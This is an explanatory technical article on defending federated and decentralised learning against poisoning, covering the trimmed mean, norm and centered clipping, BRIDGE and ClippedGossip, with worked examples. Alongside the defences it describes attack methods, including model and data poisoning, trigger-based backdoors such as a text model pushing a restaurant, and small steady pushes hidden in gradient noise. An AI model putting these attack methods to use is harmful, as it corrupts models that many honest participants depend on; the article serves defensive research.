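# Trimmed mean and clipping as defences against poisoning in decentralised averaging

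## Averaging with a server and averaging among neighbours

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold and do not share. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which averages the results into a new common model. In decentralised learning, the participants form a network without a server, and each one averages its model with those of the few others it is directly linked to.

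Federated and decentralised learning both let strangers contribute to a model. A contributor who sends a manipulated model, or who trains on manipulated data, can damage what everyone else learns. Researchers call this poisoning. Two common defences are the trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging, and clipping, which shortens any contribution that exceeds a maximum length. The server applies these defences in federated learning, but in decentralised learning each participant has to apply them alone, with much less information.

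Each participant in such a network is called a node, and the nodes it exchanges models with directly are its neighbours. Yang, Gang and Bajwa (2019), in *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning*, call systems with a server "distributed" and those without one "decentralised", but warn that other authors treat the words as synonyms or swap their meanings.

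### One round of training

The standard federated procedure is FedAvg, which Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, set out in three steps. The server sends the current global model to the participants. Each participant i trains it further on its own nᵢ examples and returns the resulting model wᵢ. The server then takes a weighted average,

w = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) wᵢ, where N is the total number of examples,

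and the next round starts from w. In a variant called FedSGD the participants return gradients instead of models. A gradient is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and it points in the direction in which the model's error rises fastest, so the server moves the model a small step the opposite way. Li and colleagues list the drawbacks of the arrangement: the server is a communication bottleneck and a single point of failure, and every participant has to trust it.

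A decentralised round also has three steps. Node i holds its own model xᵢ and takes a gradient step on its own data, which gives an intermediate model xᵢ′. It exchanges intermediate models with its neighbours. Then it averages:

xᵢ ← Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ′

In gossip averaging, each node repeatedly replaces its model with a weighted sum of its own model and its neighbours' models. The mixing weight Wᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j's model. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) requires that no weight is negative, that each node's weights sum to one, and that two honest neighbours give each other the same weight. The last condition keeps the network-wide average unchanged from step to step.

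Nodes can find suitable weights without a coordinator. Under the Metropolis rule, two neighbours tell each other how many neighbours they have, dᵢ and dⱼ, and both use

Wᵢⱼ = 1 / (max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1).

Whatever remains of the total of one goes to the node's own model.

Take three nodes in a line, A–B–C, and let each model be a single number: 0 at A, 3 at B and 9 at C. The average is 4. B has two neighbours and the others have one, so both links get weight 1/3. A and C keep 2/3 for themselves and B keeps 1/3. Leaving out the gradient steps, one round of averaging gives

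- A: (2/3)·0 + (1/3)·3 = 1
- B: (1/3)·0 + (1/3)·3 + (1/3)·9 = 4
- C: (1/3)·3 + (2/3)·9 = 7

The next round gives 2, 4 and 6, and the one after that gives about 2.7, 4 and 5.3. The nodes' values get closer to the true average, although A and C never exchange a message.

Some papers write the same update in terms of differences. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, use xᵢ ← xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ), where wᵢⱼ is the link's weight, which need not be normalised, and η is the communication step size. Setting Wᵢⱼ = η wᵢⱼ turns one form into the other. The difference form shows that a node's value changes only in response to differences between it and its neighbours' values.

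### Hostile nodes

A hostile node may send anything. Under the usual threat model, it also knows the whole system, including the honest nodes' data, models and defences, and can collude with other hostile nodes. The literature calls such nodes Byzantine, after a 1982 thought experiment about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree by messenger whether to attack a city. As He and colleagues define it, a hostile node cannot alter an honest node's state or tamper with messages between two honest nodes. They also do not address the case where one attacker creates many fake nodes.

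Few real attackers are this strong. The assumption is useful because a defence that survives it also survives crashes, faulty hardware and clumsier sabotage.

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks by what the attacker controls. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the device and can send any model or update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only some of the training examples, and the device then trains on them in the normal way. An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, which is easy to notice, or to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs carrying a trigger. Either kind of poisoning can plant a backdoor. Sun and colleagues give the example of a text model that suggests a particular restaurant whenever the user types "my favorite restaurant is".

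Plain averaging offers no protection against model poisoning. Suppose ten participants each send a server the gradient for one parameter. Nine are honest and send 0.6, 0.7 and so on up to 1.4, with a mean of 1.0. The tenth, an attacker, can make the average of all ten −5 by sending −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved more generally that if a server combines vectors by any fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single hostile participant can make the result equal any vector.

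The same attack works between neighbours, and the damage spreads. If C in the three-node line is hostile and sends 297, B averages 0, 3 and 297 and gets 100. In the next round A moves from 1 to 34, although it has no hostile neighbour.

C does not need to send a message of 297, which might arouse suspicion. Yang and colleagues describe a "lazy" strategy in which a hostile node sends the same value in every round. If C keeps sending its ordinary starting value of 9, A reaches about 8.4 and B about 8.6 after twenty rounds, and both eventually converge to 9. The two honest nodes' starting values averaged 1.5. Every message C sends is one that an honest node could have sent in the first round.

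### Hostile weight and the honest subgraph

With a server, the natural measure of the threat is the share of participants that are hostile. He and colleagues argue that in a network this share is irrelevant. One hostile node with strong links to everybody can do great harm, while a large number of them at the end of weak links can do very little. What counts is the hostile weight, the total mixing weight that an honest node gives to its hostile neighbours:

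δᵢ = Σ Wᵢⱼ, summed over the hostile neighbours j of node i.

In the example above, δ is 1/3 at B and 0 at A. Papers that use unnormalised link weights write the same sum as b. When a server weights all participants equally, δ is the fraction of participants that are hostile. With Metropolis weights, a hostile node can gain weight at node i by understating how many neighbours it has, but that weight can never exceed 1/(dᵢ + 1).

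The outcome also depends on how well the honest nodes can reach each other without going through hostile ones. The honest subgraph is the network that remains when hostile nodes and their links are removed. If it is disconnected, no method can reliably train on the combined honest data.

Connectedness comes in degrees, and the spectral gap γ measures it. He and colleagues first give each honest node its hostile weight back, adding it to the weight of the node's own model. This produces a table of weights W̃ for the honest subgraph alone. The gap is the largest γ for which

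‖W̃x − x̄‖ ≤ (1 − γ) ‖x − x̄‖

holds for every set of starting values x, where x̄ is their average and ‖·‖ is ordinary length. In words, one round of honest averaging shrinks the disagreement to at most 1 − γ of what it was. When all three nodes of the line are honest, γ is 1/3. A gap of 0 means a disconnected network, and a gap of 1 means that a single round produces full agreement. Sparse networks sit near the bottom of this range. Among the test networks of He and colleagues, nine honest nodes on a grid that wraps round at its edges have a gap of 0.131, and two tight groups of ten joined by a single link have a gap of 0.0154. In the second network a round of averaging may remove as little as 1.5% of the disagreement.

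Algebraic connectivity, written μ₂, is the corresponding measure for unnormalised link weights. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix that records the weight of each link, and it equals

μ₂ = min Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where the upper sum runs over links, the lower one over nodes, and the minimum over all values x that are not identical everywhere. A bottleneck makes μ₂ small, because the two sides of the network can disagree strongly while almost every link joins nodes that agree.

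Gaucher and colleagues also use the term spectral gap and the letter γ, but they define γ as the ratio of μ₂ to the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix. Both definitions happen to give 1/3 for the three-node line. For four nodes in a line with Metropolis weights, the definition of He and colleagues gives 0.195 and that of Gaucher and colleagues gives 0.172. Bounds from the two papers therefore cannot be compared by their γ values alone.

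### Defences built for a server

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. For each parameter, the server sorts the m values it receives, discards a fraction β at each end, and averages the rest. *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018) defines the same rule by a count, dropping b values at each end and averaging the remaining m − 2b.

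With one value dropped at each end, the rule removes −59 and 1.4 from the ten gradients above and returns 0.95. The result is the same for any value of 0.6 or less that the attacker sends, so the attacker can lower it by at most 0.05 from the honest mean.

The guarantee of Yin and colleagues requires δ ≤ β < 1/2, so the server must know an upper limit on the hostile share. If each of the m participants holds n examples drawn from one common distribution, the error of the trained model is of the order β/√n + 1/√(nm), leaving aside logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. Adding participants reduces only the second term. The first grows with β, so trimming more than necessary increases the error. They also proved that no method can improve on this order when β is proportional to δ, at least for the well-behaved (strongly convex) problems they studied. In a test with 40 machines learning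 to read handwritten digits, two machines trained on reversed labels, with 0 swapped for 9, 1 for 8 and so on. Accuracy under plain averaging fell from 88.0% to 76.8%, but with the trimmed mean it was 86.9%.

Later work found two weaknesses in the trimmed mean. First, its error can grow with the size of the model. Yin and colleagues assume that extreme gradient values are rare in every coordinate. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers a weaker assumption that bounds only the overall spread. Under that assumption, the worst-case error of the trimmed mean grows with √(δd), where d is the number of parameters, while that of the best known rules grows with √δ. The two rates differ by a factor of a thousand for a model with a million parameters. Second, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine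 Robust Optimization* that any rule that uses only the current round, including the trimmed mean, leaves an error that never goes away. Honest gradients are noisy, so an attacker can hide a small push in the same direction every round.

Clipping limits the length of a contribution and leaves its direction alone. In norm clipping, the server measures each participant's update, the difference between the returned model and the global model it started from, and rescales it:

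Δ ← Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/τ)

Clipping leaves updates shorter than the threshold τ unchanged. An early version of this defence came from differential privacy, which clips updates and adds random noise to limit what a model reveals about any one contributor. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that settings strict enough to stop a backdoor also severely reduce the model's accuracy on its main task.

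Sun and colleagues got a more hopeful result with handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each round had thirty participants, one of them always an attacker trying to make the model read certain writers' 7s as 1s. To keep its effect after averaging with 29 honest updates, the attacker has to multiply its update about thirtyfold, and clipping shortens the enlarged update. In most rounds 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A threshold of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss on the main task, even though the attacker knew the threshold and trained within it. A threshold of 5 did not stop it without added noise. The server therefore has fairly little room to set the threshold too high, and setting it too low discards honest information. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (2023) describes the same trade-off for learning among neighbours.

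Norm clipping has to let through the whole length of an honest update. Return to the ten gradients and set τ = 1.5, just above the longest honest value. The server shortens −59 to −1.5, and the average comes out at 0.75, well below the honest 1.0. Karimireddy and colleagues reduced this loss with centered clipping, which measures every vector from a centre v that is already close to the answer:

v ← v + (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

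By default, v is the previous round's aggregate. If that aggregate was 0.9, a threshold τ of 0.5 is enough to leave all nine honest values unchanged, and the result is 0.94. The threshold now has to cover only the spread among honest vectors, and each hostile participant can shift the result by at most τ/n.

To counter pushes hidden in noise, participants send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients. Averaging cancels most of the honest noise but not a steady push. The proof for centered clipping covers hostile shares up to δ = 0.1. Each clipping step multiplies the bound on the squared error inherited from the starting centre by 9.7δ, which is 0.97 at δ = 0.1, so at that limit each step reduces this bound by only 3%. The experiments tested larger hostile shares. With 25 participants training an image classifier, 5 of them hostile (11 in one of the attacks), centered clipping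 gave the best accuracy in almost every test.

All these defences assume that the server is honest. Blanchard and colleagues state this assumption and suggest running several copies of the server as a safeguard. The trimmed mean also needs a server that sees every participant's values, and an upper limit on the share of participants who are hostile. Norm clipping needs a common global model from which to measure updates, and it is harder to enforce when the server uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Centered clipping needs a server that keeps the last aggregate, and it defends against slow attacks only if the same participants stay hostile throughout.

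### What changes without the server

A node receives few inputs compared with a server. The server in the test by Yin and colleagues compared 40 gradients for each parameter, whereas a node in a ring compares its own model with those of two neighbours. If the node drops the highest and lowest values for a parameter, only one value remains. BRIDGE, in which each node applies a trimmed mean to its neighbours' models, therefore needs a densely linked network.

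Nodes that average with their neighbours also reach different results. A server gives every node the same average to restart from, but after one round in the three-node line the nodes held 1, 4 and 7. Agreement takes many rounds, and each round gives hostile nodes another chance to shift the values. Gaucher and colleagues show that the disagreement among honest nodes can shrink steadily while the bias in their common average builds up, so several rounds may leave a larger total error than one.

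Honest participants in a federated round all start from the same global model, so the gradients or updates they send differ only because their data and random samples differ. Neighbours in a decentralised network instead exchange whole models, which started the round with different parameters. An honest model from a distant part of the network can therefore look as unusual as a hostile one, and there is no shared aggregate from the previous round to use as the centre for clipping.

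A hostile node can also send different values to different neighbours. A server receives one message from each participant and sends the same model back to all. In a network without a server, a hostile node with two neighbours, such as B in the three-node line, could send a high value to one and a low value to the other. This would pull their values apart, and neither would see what the other received. Secure broadcast protocols can prevent this where every node can communicate with every other, but He and colleagues point out that they are not available in a sparse network.

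A node has an advantage over a server because it holds its own model, trained on data it knows to be honest. Poisoned models received in earlier rounds may have skewed that model, but no attacker can replace it in transit. The trimmed mean does not use this advantage, because it sorts the node's own values together with its neighbours' and treats them all alike. ClippedGossip, which He and colleagues designed for networks, uses the node's own model as the centre and clips each neighbour's difference from it.

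## Trimmed mean applied by each node to its neighbours

Fang, Yang and Bajwa (2019), in *BRIDGE*, describe a training method in which every honest node applies a trimmed mean to the models that its neighbours send. The name stands for Byzantine-resilient decentralized gradient descent. The nodes need to know a number b, an upper limit on how many nodes in the network are hostile. In each round, an honest node i does the following:

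1. It sends its current model xᵢ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
2. For each coordinate, meaning each model parameter, it discards the b largest and the b smallest of its neighbours' values.
3. It averages the remaining values together with its own. The results for all coordinates form a vector yᵢ.
4. It takes a gradient step on its own data: xᵢ ← yᵢ − s ∇fᵢ(xᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the model's average error on node i's data, and s is a step size that shrinks from round to round. The node averages before taking the gradient step, the reverse of the order described earlier, and computes the gradient at its old model. If node i has dᵢ neighbours, the average in step 3 covers dᵢ − 2b + 1 values.

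The node leaves its own value out of the sorting and so never discards it. In a direct copy of the server's trimmed mean, the node would sort its own value with the others. BRIDGE also never labels a neighbour as hostile. The node can discard a neighbour's value in one coordinate and keep its value in the next, and a neighbour that malfunctions for a few rounds regains its influence afterwards.

Suppose b is 1 and a node's own value for some parameter is 1.0. Four honest neighbours send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, and a hostile one sends 50. The node discards 50 and 0.8 and gets

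(1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 4 = 1.075.

A plain average of all six values would be 9.18, and the average of the five honest ones is 1.02. If the hostile neighbour sends 1.25 instead, the node discards 1.3 and 0.8 but keeps the hostile value, and the result is (1.0 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.25) / 4 = 1.0625. This is slightly closer to the honest average than the result of the cruder attack. Any hostile value of 1.3 or more gives 1.075 and any value of 0.8 or less gives 0.95, so in this round the hostile neighbour can only move the result within that range.

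Yang and Bajwa had earlier used the same trimming in a method called ByRDiE, which updates one coordinate at a time. For a model with d parameters, a full ByRDiE update takes d rounds of communication across the network, each with a new gradient computation, while BRIDGE needs only one round. Fang and colleagues also define versions of BRIDGE that replace trimming with other rules, such as the coordinate-wise median, which does not require b, but their proofs cover only the trimmed mean.

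### Why a surviving hostile value does limited harm

Suppose that a hostile value survives in some coordinate. At most b neighbours are hostile and one of them is still present, so the b values discarded at the top must include at least one honest value. The same holds at the bottom. The surviving hostile value therefore lies between two honest values, and the node could have obtained it as a weighted average of them. In the example,

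1.25 = 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 1.3.

Substituting this into the node's result gives

1.0625 = 0.25 · 1.0 + 0.25 · 0.9 + 0.25 · 1.1 + 0.025 · 0.8 + 0.225 · 1.3.

The right-hand side contains only honest values, and its weights add up to one. The hostile neighbour can change these weights by changing its message, but it cannot introduce a value from outside the range of the honest values.

Without the gradient steps, the highest honest value in the network can therefore never rise and the lowest can never fall. This rules out the "lazy" attack described earlier. But the three-node line in that example is too sparse for trimming, because neither honest node has enough neighbours.

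### Which networks have enough links

BRIDGE requires every node to have at least 2b + 1 neighbours, so that at least one neighbour's value remains after trimming. This condition is not sufficient, because trimming may also discard the honest values that carry information from one part of the network to another.

Researchers first worked out the additional requirement for resilient consensus, a simpler problem in which each node holds a number and the honest nodes must converge to a common value within the range of their starting numbers. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) proved that a condition on the network is necessary and sufficient for solving this problem by updating the numbers step by step. A second report under the same title (2012) gave a more intuitive condition that is also necessary and sufficient.

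LeBlanc and colleagues (2013) expressed the requirement as a property called r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. Trimming leads to agreement if the honest subgraph is (b + 1)-robust. Suppose one group is the honest nodes with the highest value and the other is those with the lowest. Some node in one of the groups has at least b + 1 honest neighbours with less extreme values. It discards at most b of these values, so at least one remains in its average and moves the node's own value away from the extreme.

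Fang and colleagues state their condition in terms of reduced graphs. A reduced graph is formed by deleting the hostile nodes and their links, then removing b more incoming links from each honest node. Links are directed, so removing the link from B to A does not remove the link from A to B. The guarantee for BRIDGE requires every reduced graph to contain at least b + 1 nodes that can each reach every other node, directly or through intermediaries. Fang and colleagues call such a set of nodes a source component.

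Two small networks show the difference between having enough neighbours and having enough links in the right places. In both, b is 1 and every node has exactly three neighbours.

- **Four nodes, all linked to each other.** If one is hostile, three honest nodes remain, and each receives values from the other two. After ignoring one link, each still listens to one other node. Tracing these links backwards always leads to a loop of two or three nodes, and three nodes have room for only one such loop. Its members can reach everyone, so the network passes.
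- **Two triangles, with a link from each corner to the matching corner of the other triangle.** Every node can ignore its one link to the other triangle. The network then splits in two and fails the test. If one triangle holds 0 and the other 1, each node discards the only value that differs from its own, and the triangles never agree, even if nobody is hostile.

Checking a large network this way is hard because the test has to cover every combination of links that the nodes could ignore. A single node with 24 honest neighbours and b = 4 can ignore four of those links in 10,626 ways. Fang and colleagues call finding an efficient way to check an open problem, but they observed that networks with randomly placed links often pass if every node has more than 2b neighbours.

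### What the convergence proof guarantees

If the network passes the test and the gradients are bounded, the honest nodes' models converge to a common model, whatever data the nodes hold. With a step size proportional to 1/t, the disagreement after t rounds is on the order of √d / t for a model with d parameters.

Averaging can converge much faster than the constants in the proof imply. With four fully linked nodes, one of them hostile, the range of the honest values in each coordinate at least halves in every round of averaging, whatever the hostile node sends. This is because each honest node averages its own value with the middle one of the three it receives, which always lies within the range of the other two honest nodes' values. For the same network, the proof's bound on how much the starting values still matter shrinks by only about one part in 60 quadrillion every 24 rounds.

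Agreement does not make the common model a good one. To show that it is, Fang and colleagues assume that all nodes draw their data from the same distribution and that the error is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum. Leaving aside constants and the confidence level, each honest node's model then ends up within about

√(d ‖α‖² / n)

of the best possible model, where n is the number of examples per node. The vector α gives each honest node a weight, the weights add up to one, and ‖α‖² is the sum of their squares. If r honest nodes counted equally, ‖α‖² would be 1/r, and training would benefit fully from all the honest data. If one node had all the weight, ‖α‖² would be 1, and cooperation would bring no benefit. BRIDGE falls somewhere in between. The nodes cannot calculate where, because α depends on what the hostile nodes send.

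The error of a neural network is not convex, so the proof covers its training only if training starts close enough to a stationary point (a model at which the gradient is zero) and the error is strongly convex in the region around that point.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of a common distribution. If all honest gradients have the same expected value, then so does any weighted average of them. Unequal weights therefore make the average noisier without biasing it, but they do introduce a bias when the honest nodes' data come from different distributions.

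### Unequal weights and the wrong average

Ordinary gossip averaging preserves the network-wide average because its mixing weights are symmetric, and trimming breaks this symmetry. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, analyse the effect by comparing a node's result with a fixed weighted average of its own model and its honest neighbours' models. They call the weights in this average virtual because the node never uses them explicitly. The distance between the node's result and this average is at most a constant ρ times the distance from the average to the farthest honest model in the neighbourhood.

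For the trimmed mean, *On the Tradeoff between Privacy Preservation and Byzantine-Robustness in Decentralized Learning* (Ye, Zhu and Ling, 2023) takes every virtual weight at a node to be 1/(h + 1), where h is the node's number of honest neighbours. Two neighbours with different numbers of honest neighbours therefore give each other different weights. Even if trimming worked perfectly and ρ were zero, the nodes would agree on an average that weights each node's starting value in proportion to its h + 1. The value of a node with 29 honest neighbours would count three times as much as that of a node with nine.

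In the three-node line from earlier, for example, the end nodes use weights of 1/2 and the middle node uses 1/3. If all three nodes are honest and average without trimming, their starting values of 0, 3 and 9 count in the ratio 2 : 3 : 2, and the nodes converge to 27/7, or about 3.86, instead of the true average of 4.

Wu, Chen and Ling measure this imbalance by χ², the average squared amount by which the total weight that a node receives differs from one. They show that the error remaining after long training is at most of the order

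(ρ²r + χ²)(σ² + ζ²),

where r is the number of honest nodes, σ² the sampling noise in their gradients and ζ² the heterogeneity of their data. The bound applies when ρ is small enough for the nodes to reach agreement. Their own rule, iterative outlier scissor, starts from symmetric weights and repeatedly discards the whole model that lies farthest from the weighted average. This keeps the virtual weights symmetric, so χ² is zero.

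No rule can remove the bias completely when the nodes' data differ, as Su and Vaidya (2016) showed for models with a single parameter. For example, suppose four nodes are all linked to each other, one of them may be hostile, and the error at each node is the squared distance from the value that best fits its data. That value is 0 for three of the nodes. The fourth follows the protocol exactly as if its value were 4. If it is honest, the best common value is 1. If it is hostile and made its data up, the best value for the honest nodes is 0. The other three nodes receive the same messages in both cases, so they reach the same answer, which must be wrong in at least one of them.

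Su and Vaidya therefore set a weaker goal, in which the honest nodes minimise some weighted average of their errors and all but b of them are guaranteed a substantial weight. Sundaram and Gharesifard (2018) studied trimming in networks where nodes receive values only from their neighbours. They proved that, with enough links, the honest nodes end up between the lowest and highest values they would have chosen alone.

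More links reduce the remaining error. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, applied the trimmed mean to a reinforcement-learning task in which nodes jointly estimate the long-term reward of a fixed policy, although each sees only its own rewards. Their bound on the lasting error caused by the attack and the trimming is proportional to the spread of the honest nodes' rewards, multiplied by

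D = r/m − 1,

where m is the smallest number of values that any honest node averages after trimming. Take 48 honest and two hostile nodes, with two values trimmed at each end. D is about 0.04 if every node has a link to every other, and about 1.3 if each has 24 neighbours.

Such worst-case bounds can be very pessimistic. Wu, Chen and Ling's proof guarantees agreement only if ρ is below λ/(8√r), where λ is at most 1 and measures how well the virtual weights spread information. With 48 honest nodes, the limit is 0.018 at best. For a large model at a node with 24 neighbours, two of them hostile, Ye and colleagues' upper bound on ρ for the trimmed mean is about 2.6, more than a hundred times that limit. Fang and colleagues nevertheless trained successfully on networks of about this size and density.

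### Inside the box but outside the hull

A node trims each coordinate separately. This guarantees that each coordinate of the result stays between the lowest and highest honest values for that coordinate. But the weights on the honest models can differ between coordinates, so the result may lie outside their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of whole honest models.

In an example with four fully linked nodes and b = 1, the honest nodes hold (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and the hostile node sends (0,0,0). For the first coordinate, the node that holds (1,0,0) receives three zeros, discards two, and averages the remaining zero with its own 1 to get 0.5. For the second coordinate, it receives 1, 0 and 0, discards the 1 and one zero, and averages the remaining zero with its own 0 to get 0. The third coordinate works the same way, so the node's new model is (0.5,0,0). The other two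 honest nodes get (0,0.5,0) and (0,0,0.5).

In every weighted average of the original models, the three coordinates add up to 1, but in the new models they add up to 0.5. If the hostile node keeps sending zeros and the nodes take no gradient steps, the sum halves every round and the honest nodes converge to (0,0,0), a corner of the box. Each parameter was originally non-zero at only one honest node, and trimming has removed all three of those values.

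A rule that keeps the result inside the hull needs far more nodes. Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, cite the bound that Vaidya and others proved for agreement on vectors: with n nodes, b of them hostile, and d parameters, staying inside the hull requires

n > (d + 1) b.

The case of two parameters and three nodes shows why. The three models form the corners of a triangle, and one of the nodes may be hostile. A safe result has to lie on the line between the two honest models. Since any of the three nodes could be the hostile one, the result has to lie on all three sides of the triangle, and no point does. For a linear digit classifier with 784 inputs and ten outputs, which has 7,840 weights, tolerating a single hostile node would require at least 7,842 nodes. Vaidya's *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus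 in Incomplete Graphs* (2013) extends the analysis to networks where some pairs of nodes are not linked, and derives a condition on the links that again implies a minimum number of nodes.

Cambus and colleagues consider the hull too strict a standard for large models and propose that the result should lie in the smallest ball containing all the honest models, or in a moderately enlarged version of it. They prove that a server can always produce a result within the ball enlarged by a factor of less than √2 when a majority of participants is honest. In the example, the point (0,0,0) lies inside even the unenlarged ball, because it is 0.58 from the centre and the radius is 0.82. A result can therefore meet this standard and still have lost what each honest model had learned.

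### Tests on handwritten digits

Fang and colleagues tested BRIDGE on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They divided 60,000 training images equally among 50 nodes and linked each pair of nodes with probability 0.5, so each node had about 24 neighbours on average. Two or four randomly chosen nodes were hostile and sent random vectors to all their neighbours in every round. For the linear classifier, the researchers checked that the networks met the reduced-graph condition.

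Without hostile nodes, the linear classifier recognised 88% of 10,000 test images with either plain averaging or the trimmed mean, so trimming did not visibly reduce accuracy when the nodes held similar data. Plain averaging failed with two hostile nodes and did even worse with four, while BRIDGE still learned a fairly accurate model. ByRDiE also withstood two hostile nodes, but it had to exchange thousands of times as many values to reach its final result. The researchers then trained a small neural network, which their proof covers only near a stationary point. It reached between 92% and 95% accuracy without attackers, and BRIDGE again withstood attacks that made plain averaging fail.

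The attack in these tests was weak. The hostile nodes sent random vectors without adapting them to the honest models, so the vectors were more like the value of 50 in the first example than the value of 1.25. These nodes also made up only 4% or 8% of the network.

Another test of the linear classifier used data whose distribution differed between nodes. Each node held images of a single digit, and each digit was held by only five of the 50 nodes. Accuracy was as good as with evenly mixed data when there were no hostile nodes or two, but it fell by about nine percentage points when there were four. A competing method by Peng and Ling lost about as much accuracy. Fang and colleagues point out that if all four hostile nodes hold the same digit, 80% of that digit's images drop out of training. No averaging rule can recover those images. When each node held two digits and each digit was spread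 over ten nodes, even four hostile nodes caused no loss of accuracy.

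## Clipping neighbours' models around a node's own model

Clipping keeps every neighbour's model in the average but limits how far each one can move the result, so it works even with a single neighbour. Trimming, by contrast, discards values, so a node needs many neighbours to use it.

### Three procedures with one name

Many training programs clip gradients, which means they shorten a very long gradient, such as one from a batch of unusual examples, so that a single step does not change the model too much. This keeps training stable, but clipping its own gradient does not protect a node from other nodes.

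Norm clipping, described earlier, limits the length of the updates that participants send to a server. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) uses it when only some participants take part in each round and hostile ones may by chance form the majority. In its tests, a hostile majority sent a vector pointing from the current model back to the starting one, and none of the robust averaging rules withstood this attack without clipping.

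Own-model clipping limits the difference between a neighbour's model and the node's own. Neighbours exchange whole models, and a model's length is weak evidence of whether it is honest. In the trimmed-mean example, the node holds 1.0 and its honest neighbours hold 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3, so the honest average is 1.02. Suppose the hostile neighbour sends −50. A limit on length has to be at least 1.3 to leave the honest values unchanged. A limit of 1.3 turns −50 into −1.3, and the average of the six values is 0.63. A limit of 0.3 on the difference from 1.0 also leaves the honest values unchanged, but it turns −50 into 0.7, and the average is 0.97.

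### The ClippedGossip rule

In ClippedGossip, He and colleagues build own-model clipping into gossip averaging. Node i replaces its model with

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ Clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ), where Clip(z, τ) = z · min(1, τ / ‖z‖).

The node subtracts its own model from each neighbour's model and clips the difference if it exceeds a threshold. It then multiplies each clipped difference by that neighbour's mixing weight and adds the results to its own model. If the threshold is large enough that nothing is clipped, this is ordinary gossip averaging.

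Suppose the hostile neighbour in the example sends 50, as it did before, all six values have a weight of 1/6, and τ is 0.3. The differences are −0.2, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 49. Only the last exceeds the threshold, and the node shortens it to 0.3. The new value is

1.0 + (−0.2 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 6 ≈ 1.07.

Plain averaging gives about 9.2, and the trimmed mean gave 1.075. If the node had ignored the hostile neighbour and given that neighbour's weight to its own value, the result would be about 1.02. The hostile neighbour therefore moved the node by 0.05, its weight multiplied by the threshold, and no other message could move it further. In general, the hostile neighbours of a node can together move it by at most δτ in one round. A state-override attack, in which a hostile neighbour replaces a node's model with one of its own choice, therefore cannot succeed in a single round.

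Unlike trimming, clipping can let the honest nodes move outside the range of their own values. Suppose five honest nodes all hold 1.0 and are linked to each other and to one hostile node, which keeps sending 50. With equal weights and τ fixed at 0.3, every honest node moves to 1.05 in the first round and 1.10 in the second. After twenty rounds they all hold 2.0, whereas with a trimmed mean they would have stayed at 1.0. In training, the honest gradients pull the models back, but this drift is why the threshold should fall as the honest nodes approach agreement.

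### Momentum against small, steady pushes

An attacker can also stay below the threshold and push a little in the same direction every round. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for server rules without memory, this attack leaves an error of at least order δσ²/μ in some strongly convex problems. Here σ² is the sampling noise and μ measures how sharply the error curves around its minimum, so the attacker can move the model further when the minimum is flatter.

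Their remedy is momentum, and He and colleagues have every node compute it locally. All honest nodes start from the same model. In each round, node i does the following:

1. It computes a gradient gᵢ on a random batch of its own data.
2. It updates its momentum: mᵢ ← (1 − a) mᵢ + a gᵢ.
3. It takes a step along the momentum instead of the gradient: xᵢ′ = xᵢ − s mᵢ.
4. It exchanges xᵢ′ with its neighbours.
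5. It applies ClippedGossip to xᵢ′ and the models it has received, and the result is its new model xᵢ.

Here s is the step size, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly old gradients lose weight in the momentum. With a = 0.1, the momentum is roughly an average over the last ten gradients.

Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A hostile node that always acts as if its gradient were 0.5 is only one standard deviation below the mean, so it doesn't stand out. With a = 0.1, momentum averages out some of the random error in the honest gradients, and the standard deviation of the honest momenta is only about 0.11. The hostile node's momentum is still 0.5, because averaging doesn't change a constant, and this is now more than four standard deviations below the honest mean.

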